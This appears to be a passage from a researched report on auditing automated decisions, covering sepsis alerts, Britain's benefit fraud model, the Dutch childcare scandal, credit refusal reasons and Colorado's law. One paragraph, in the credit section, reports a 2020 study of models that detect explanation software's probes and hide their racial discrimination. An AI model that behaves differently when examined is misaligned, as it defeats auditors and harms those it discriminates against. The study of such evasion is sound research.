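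A warning need not lead straight to a shutdown, so the hospital can use two rules. After eight misses in a month, an analyst should read those eight patients' records, which takes perhaps a day. After 20 misses in a quarter, the clinical safety officer should restore full routine checks for everyone and decide whether to switch the alert off.

That decision depends on what would happen without the alert. In the earlier example, nurses working alone noticed 70% of ill patients in time. If the nurses and the alert together now catch less than 70% in any group, the hospital should switch the alert off. It should do so without waiting for any count if the alert is running an untested version or has stopped receiving oxygen readings. A benefits office can suspend a fraud model sooner, because the model's false alarms do more harm than its misses.

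Sabuncuoglu and colleagues have written software that automatically collects test results and attaches them to the claims in an assurance case. Such a tool could reopen the sensitivity claim as soon as it recorded 20 misses in a quarter. Software cannot help much with very small groups, because a group with two ill patients a month would take ten months to produce the 20 cases in this example.

### Epic's sepsis model

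Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the independent evaluation mentioned earlier. It used the records of 27,697 patients hospitalized at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model detected a third of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

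Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise (quoted in University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order could raise the model's score without giving the doctor new information.

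In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better at ranking patients by risk at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

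The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied greatly between hospitals. It was 14 at one and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different miss rate. At 60% sensitivity, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before the hour ended and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the figure there from 60% to about 42%.

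The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that matched differences in sepsis rates. This is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well within each group. But they compared rankings and typical scores, and a hospital also needs to know how many cases the model misses in each group at the threshold the hospital uses.

Like the ward alert's records, the study could miss cases of sepsis because it counted only patients for whom staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could also prompt staff to place those orders, which would add the patient to the recorded cases and make the alert seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues offer some reassurance on this second problem, since recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical rate after the new version was introduced.

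A hospital can avoid influencing staff by running the model silently before launch. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, storing a score every 15 minutes without showing it to anyone. Among the same 198,494 visits, they counted 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases of sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a year could easily mistake the resulting change in case numbers for a change in the model.

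They also checked the model's performance for all patients together every week for almost six months and found no decline. By the broadest definition, there were about 21 cases a week among Black patients and fewer than two among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, so a weekly check of the smallest groups would have produced mostly noise.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Many hospitals may not know how well either version works for their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong and colleagues, analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Of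 the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have run these tests. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could say yes after a single test before launch.

### Britain's benefit fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has monitored its fraud model for Universal Credit advances by group for several years, at first with almost no public disclosure. It began using the model in 2021–22, and the National Audit Office soon noted some evidence of bias against older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. After criticism from the Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses in its accounts for 2023–24, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias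 in its automated systems says committee*.

The February 2024 analysis nevertheless became public only through the charity's freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities both in whom the model referred to caseworkers and in what the caseworkers decided. DWP had not tested for disparities by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment because its safeguards applied to everyone. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that DWP also redacted which age groups and nationalities fared worse.

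DWP published much more in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and counts a referral as correct if a caseworker then refused the payment:

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
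| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model wrongly referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Referrals were about as likely to be correct for both groups, which makes the disparity look smaller than it is, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Wrong referrals were at least 2.8 times as common for people aged 55 to 65 as for those aged 35 to 44. A wrong referral typically did little harm, since the median delay was one day, but that figure covers only approved requests. It leaves out honest claimants whom caseworkers wrongly refused, because their cases count as correct referrals.

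Parts of DWP's method are better than most. It mixes requests the model rated high-risk with a random sample of low-risk ones, and caseworkers don't know the risk rating or that the model sent the request. This makes it harder for them to defer to the model, and the random sample gives DWP a way to find fraud the model missed. However, the assessment doesn't report a miss rate for any group.

DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age, because fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had given usable answers to the department's equality questions. The department also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

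DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 transparency record, says that DWP retrains the model after a significant fall in performance or if a fairness assessment finds disparities. The record gives no threshold for either, and DWP withheld the version number, so outsiders cannot tell which version a published disparity belongs to.

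The direct benefit seems modest. In a letter to MPs that month, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected. It credits its wider fraud controls with preventing much more. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. That is easier to justify for a tool that directly saves less than £2 million a year than for one that prevents serious harm.

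In August 2026 the IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP had shown the IMA, partly through classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals so much more often. A model can produce disparities between groups without using group membership as an input, as the American care-management algorithm did with race.

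Two months later an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that DWP replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November DWP was testing another model to help choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review.

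### Reporting incidents

Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to regulators. Each report usually describes one event, and staff may never file one for a missed alert, because the patient simply seems to have become sicker.

A disparity can go unnoticed even if staff report every error. Before its repair, the hospital's alert missed 160 ill patients in group A and 160 in group B. If staff had reported every miss, a regulator would have received the same number of reports from each group. Group A had 800 ill patients and group B had 400, so the alert missed 20% of ill patients in A and 40% in B. A regulator would need those totals to see the disparity, but incident reports rarely include them and often leave out the patient's ethnicity.

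The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* more widely. Under Article 3, the term includes a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could therefore count even if nobody was physically hurt. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. Once the duty applies, developers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and deployers will have to tell the developer about any they find.

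It is hard to decide when a disparity becomes a breach. A miss rate rises gradually, whereas an intensive care admission happens on a specific date, and a developer can spend months arguing that a difference between groups is lawful. Some incident databases already accept statistical findings. OECD's *Bias in UK's AI System for Detecting Benefits Fraud* (2024), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, lists the DWP case based on the department's own analysis. The hospital should likewise treat 20 misses in a quarter as an incident in itself, and report it to the developer with the number of ill patients in each group, so that other hospitals can check their own miss rates.

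## Giving people notice, reasons and an appeal

When the hospital counts missed cases, it finds only the errors that reach its own records. Britain's benefits department likewise overlooks honest claimants whom its caseworkers wrongly refuse. Those claimants know the refusal is a mistake, and an appeal may be the only way for the department to find out.

Redress belongs in a safety argument because it limits harm and reveals errors that tests missed. A family that gets its benefits back within a week might miss one rent payment instead of losing its home. But an appeal achieves little if people cannot find out why the decision went against them, or if the reviewer applies the same bad rule, as happened for years in the Netherlands.

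### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims later. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher action on fraud after news reports about a gang that had claimed Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians. The authority began using a risk model trained on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but the model's output did not include the reasons for those scores.

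A small error could cost a parent the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost €11,500 a year, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parent paying €1,500. If she could prove only €1,200 of her payments, the authority would demand the full €10,000 back. Under a proportional rule, she would have owed about €260. Officials often classed parents with large debts as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

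Officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud could also stop the benefits of every parent who used it, without looking at each family's case. The National Ombudsman investigated one such case, involving more than 200 families, and in 2017 called for the authority to compensate them. That March, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser there and by 2026 the junior minister in charge of compensation, had written in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should pay compensation. Her managers did not follow her advice.

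Parents who objected often waited far beyond the legal deadline for a response, and many never learned which document was missing. When parents went to court, the authority supplied incomplete files and judges accepted its reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later admitted that it had upheld it for too long.

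The Dutch privacy regulator reported in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018 the authority still held unneeded records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people suspected of fraud. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself for an "unprecedented injustice".

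By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report. The number of recognised victims is higher than the 30,000 or so parents usually described as wrongly accused of fraud, partly because parents also qualify if the rules were too harsh in their case. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is €40,418. Total compensation had passed €1.7 billion, according to Eerste Kamer (2026), a Dutch Senate document.

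Compensation for further losses, such as a home or business, is much slower. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Palmen to parliament in July, reports more than 20,000 claims and gives an expected total of about 26,000. The committee that originally handled them would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government has moved parents to faster schemes and aims to finish paying by the end of 2027. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties the government pays for late decisions no longer work as an incentive.

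The same month, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Palmen rejects this. She says the authority's postal records can prove that it sent a parent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She also refuses to reassess everyone, because that would put families through the process again. This is humane, but it means nobody is likely to establish the true figure.

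### What the model caused

The model made non-Dutch applicants more likely to face a check, but a separate all-or-nothing rule turned a gap of €300 into a debt of €10,000. A parent picked at random for a check would have received the same bill. The authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, but the rule stayed in force for another year.

The criteria for compensation also point to officials. Palmen's letter lists five signs that they were biased against a parent:

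- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They asked for too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask again when information was incomplete.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these requires an algorithm. A bias audit of the model could have found the disparity by nationality and led to a fairer choice of whom to check, but the checks would have been just as ruinous. Only a change in the law, or a court willing to interpret it differently, could have made them less harmful. The hazard analysis for a benefits model therefore has to include what officials do to a person after the model flags them.

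### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an *adverse action notice*. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

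With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with other people's. The commentary accepts more than one comparison, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

| | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 26 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 24 |
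| Total | 45 | 60 | 72 |

The applicant loses the most points for her debts (10) when compared with people who just passed, and for her short credit history (14) when compared with all applicants. Both explanations are correct, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

A complex model has no separate points to compare, so lenders often use *Shapley values*. These assign each input a share of the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and a typical applicant's. Software starts with the typical applicant, swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the prediction. It then averages each detail's effect over every possible order of swaps.

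Those averages can hide what a refused applicant most needs to know, which is whether fixing one problem would lower her estimated risk. Suppose a typical applicant has a 5% risk of default, and two lenders both put the risk at 25% for a refused applicant with high debts and an irregular income. Lender X's model raises the risk only when both problems are present, so whichever problem the software adds first has no effect and the second adds 20 points. Lender Y's model raises the risk to 25% if either problem is present, so the first adds 20 points and the second adds nothing. Under both models, each problem averages 10 points.

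Both lenders would give her the same two reasons with the same weight. Paying off her debts would lower her risk to 5% at Lender X, but at Lender Y it would make no difference unless her income also became regular.

A dishonest lender could also hide discrimination from the software used to explain its decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but switched to answers that did not depend on race when they detected the artificial records that explanation software uses to probe them. The software's explanations therefore did not show the role of race.

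Even an honest and useful reason explains the decision about only one person. The lender that refused 800 of 1,000 applicants from one group could send each of the 800 an accurate notice citing a short credit history, and none of them would learn that it had refused only 200 of 1,000 applicants from another group.

### Two European rulings

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They are allowed only in certain circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and the person can usually contest them and ask for a human to step in.

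After a bank refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, for details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank might not know how the agency had produced the score. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

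In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough unless she could understand it. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she can see.

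The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That would help the applicant above, because Lender X would have to tell her that lower debts alone would be enough, and Lender Y would have to tell her that they would not.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's repealed 2024 AI Act, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It requires deployers to tell people beforehand that they use automated technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and explain how to find out more.

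The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data, but not an opinion, prediction or score. They can also ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

The Act does not expressly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require them. A deployer could not cite only its "internal standards or policies", and would have to disclose any score or inference behind the main reasons. However, "the applicant's health condition information" would count as a specific reason under the draft, although it would not tell an applicant what to correct.

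The department revised the draft in October, and business groups still object to it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber also opposes a presumption that a system influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and reached the same conclusion because, as it points out, a reviewer may agree with a system for independent reasons. But deployers can rebut the presumption with evidence, and they hold the records. Without the presumption, an applicant would have almost no way to prove that the reviewer had merely followed the score.

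The law exempts much of what it might seem to cover. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law as expanding to healthcare organisations, but the Act exempts most uses by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, as well as medical devices that the FDA oversees. The hospital's alert would probably be exempt on both grounds. Most insurers count as complying if they follow a separate state law. A lender is covered, but it can use its federal notice if that notice also meets the state's requirements. The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so a risk model like the Dutch one might be exempt.

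Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation generally gets 60 days to do so before enforcement begins, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs less than half of one extra employee's time. Crenshaw reports that the department plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

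Enforcement could also start late. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act, and in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it or any replacement passed in that session. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The new law removes most of what xAI objected to, which may end the case.

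California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. With some exceptions, they require businesses to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they apply only where the technology replaces human judgement, and they do not cover public benefits.

### Whether rights can replace testing

The 2024 Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and required deployers to assess their systems' impact and manage the risks. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC criticises the new law for removing these duties. Individuals also cannot sue under the new law, although they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

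Goodwin replies that companies might test their systems anyway. In discrimination cases, the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids any contract term that shifts one party's liability to the other. A developer that can no longer shift its liability to customers has a good reason to look for disparities. This improves on the contracts described earlier, in which a developer could cap its liability at a year's fees.

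But the incentive depends on someone suing, and a claimant usually needs evidence of a disparity first. The law requires companies to keep records for three years to prove that they complied, but it does not require them to measure errors by group. A company could reasonably fear that a test would only create evidence against it. Individual rights therefore cannot replace a duty to test the whole system, but they would still be needed alongside one, because even an accurate model makes mistakes about individuals that somebody has to correct.

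### Reading appeal data

Appeals are not a reliable measure of accuracy, though organisations often treat them as one. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 16 win. The success rate is 80%, but if the reviewers judged correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be as low as 1.6% (16 of 1,000). Any number of the 980 refusals that were not appealed could also be wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate lower among those who did not. But people who are ill, afraid or unable to read the letter may not appeal even if their case is strong.

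A 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an AI tool used in decisions about nursing care had an error rate above 90%, because patients had won more than 90% of appeals. But according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the success rate of appeals does not establish the error rate across all decisions.

To estimate the error rate, the office should have independent reviewers check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 10 out of 100 were wrong, then about 98 of the 980 unappealed refusals were probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 170. The office would then have a reason to reopen the rest.

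Counts of successful appeals can also mislead an office about which group the system treats worse. Suppose the office refuses 500 people from each of two groups. In the first group 15 appeal and 12 win, while in the second five appeal and four win. The success rate is 80% in both, but a manager who counts successful appeals will see three times as many errors in the first group. That difference may arise only because the second group finds it harder to appeal.

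The Dutch compensation scheme shows how many errors an office can miss if it waits for complaints. Officials gave applicants a quick test and later a fuller assessment. According to the progress report, the quick test turned down roughly 40,000 people, and the fuller assessment recognised about 14,740 of them, more than a third, as victims. Applicants filed only 2,827 objections to the quick test. They had less reason to object because a fuller assessment was coming, but officials who relied on objections alone would have found at most a fifth of these errors.

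A low success rate on appeal is no more reliable. As long as the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule, a parent could lose an appeal because the reviewer had applied it correctly. Settlements also distort success rates. In the compensation scheme, officials wholly or partly upheld 37% of the objections they decided, but nearly half of all closed cases ended without a decision, often because the parent had accepted a settlement.

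### What a working appeal needs

People need enough time to collect evidence for an appeal, and the benefits office needs a deadline for its answer. In late 2025 the committee that advises on objections to Dutch compensation decisions took an average of 21 weeks once it had a complete file. That is too long for a family with no income, so a benefits office should generally keep paying, and should not collect a disputed debt, until it has decided the appeal.

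The decision letter should name the data that counted against the person, say what is missing and explain what would change the result. For example, it should say "We have no receipt for March" rather than "Your application contained irregularities", which gives the person nothing to answer.

The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome and to challenge the rule behind it. Colorado's definition of human review is a good start, but a reviewer who can correct a wrong address but not a wrong score will leave many errors in place. A reviewer who has to apply a rule that produces absurd debts should be able to refer the rule to someone who can suspend it.

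The office also has to correct the same error for people who did not appeal. Suppose 12 of the 16 successful appellants lost their benefits because the software read a blank income field as zero hours of work. The office can search the other 980 cases for the same blank and reopen every one it finds. In Robodebt, by contrast, the government accepted individual tribunal rulings but kept using the unlawful method on everyone else.

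Patients whom the hospital's alert misses are harder to notify, because they haven't been refused anything and so don't get a letter. The hospital has to find them by reviewing patients' notes, then tell them what happened. English hospitals already have a legal duty to be open with patients about serious safety incidents. If a patient or relative reports a missed decline, the hospital should check whether the alert failed, search its logs for other patients affected by the same fault, and add each confirmed case to the monthly count for that patient's group.
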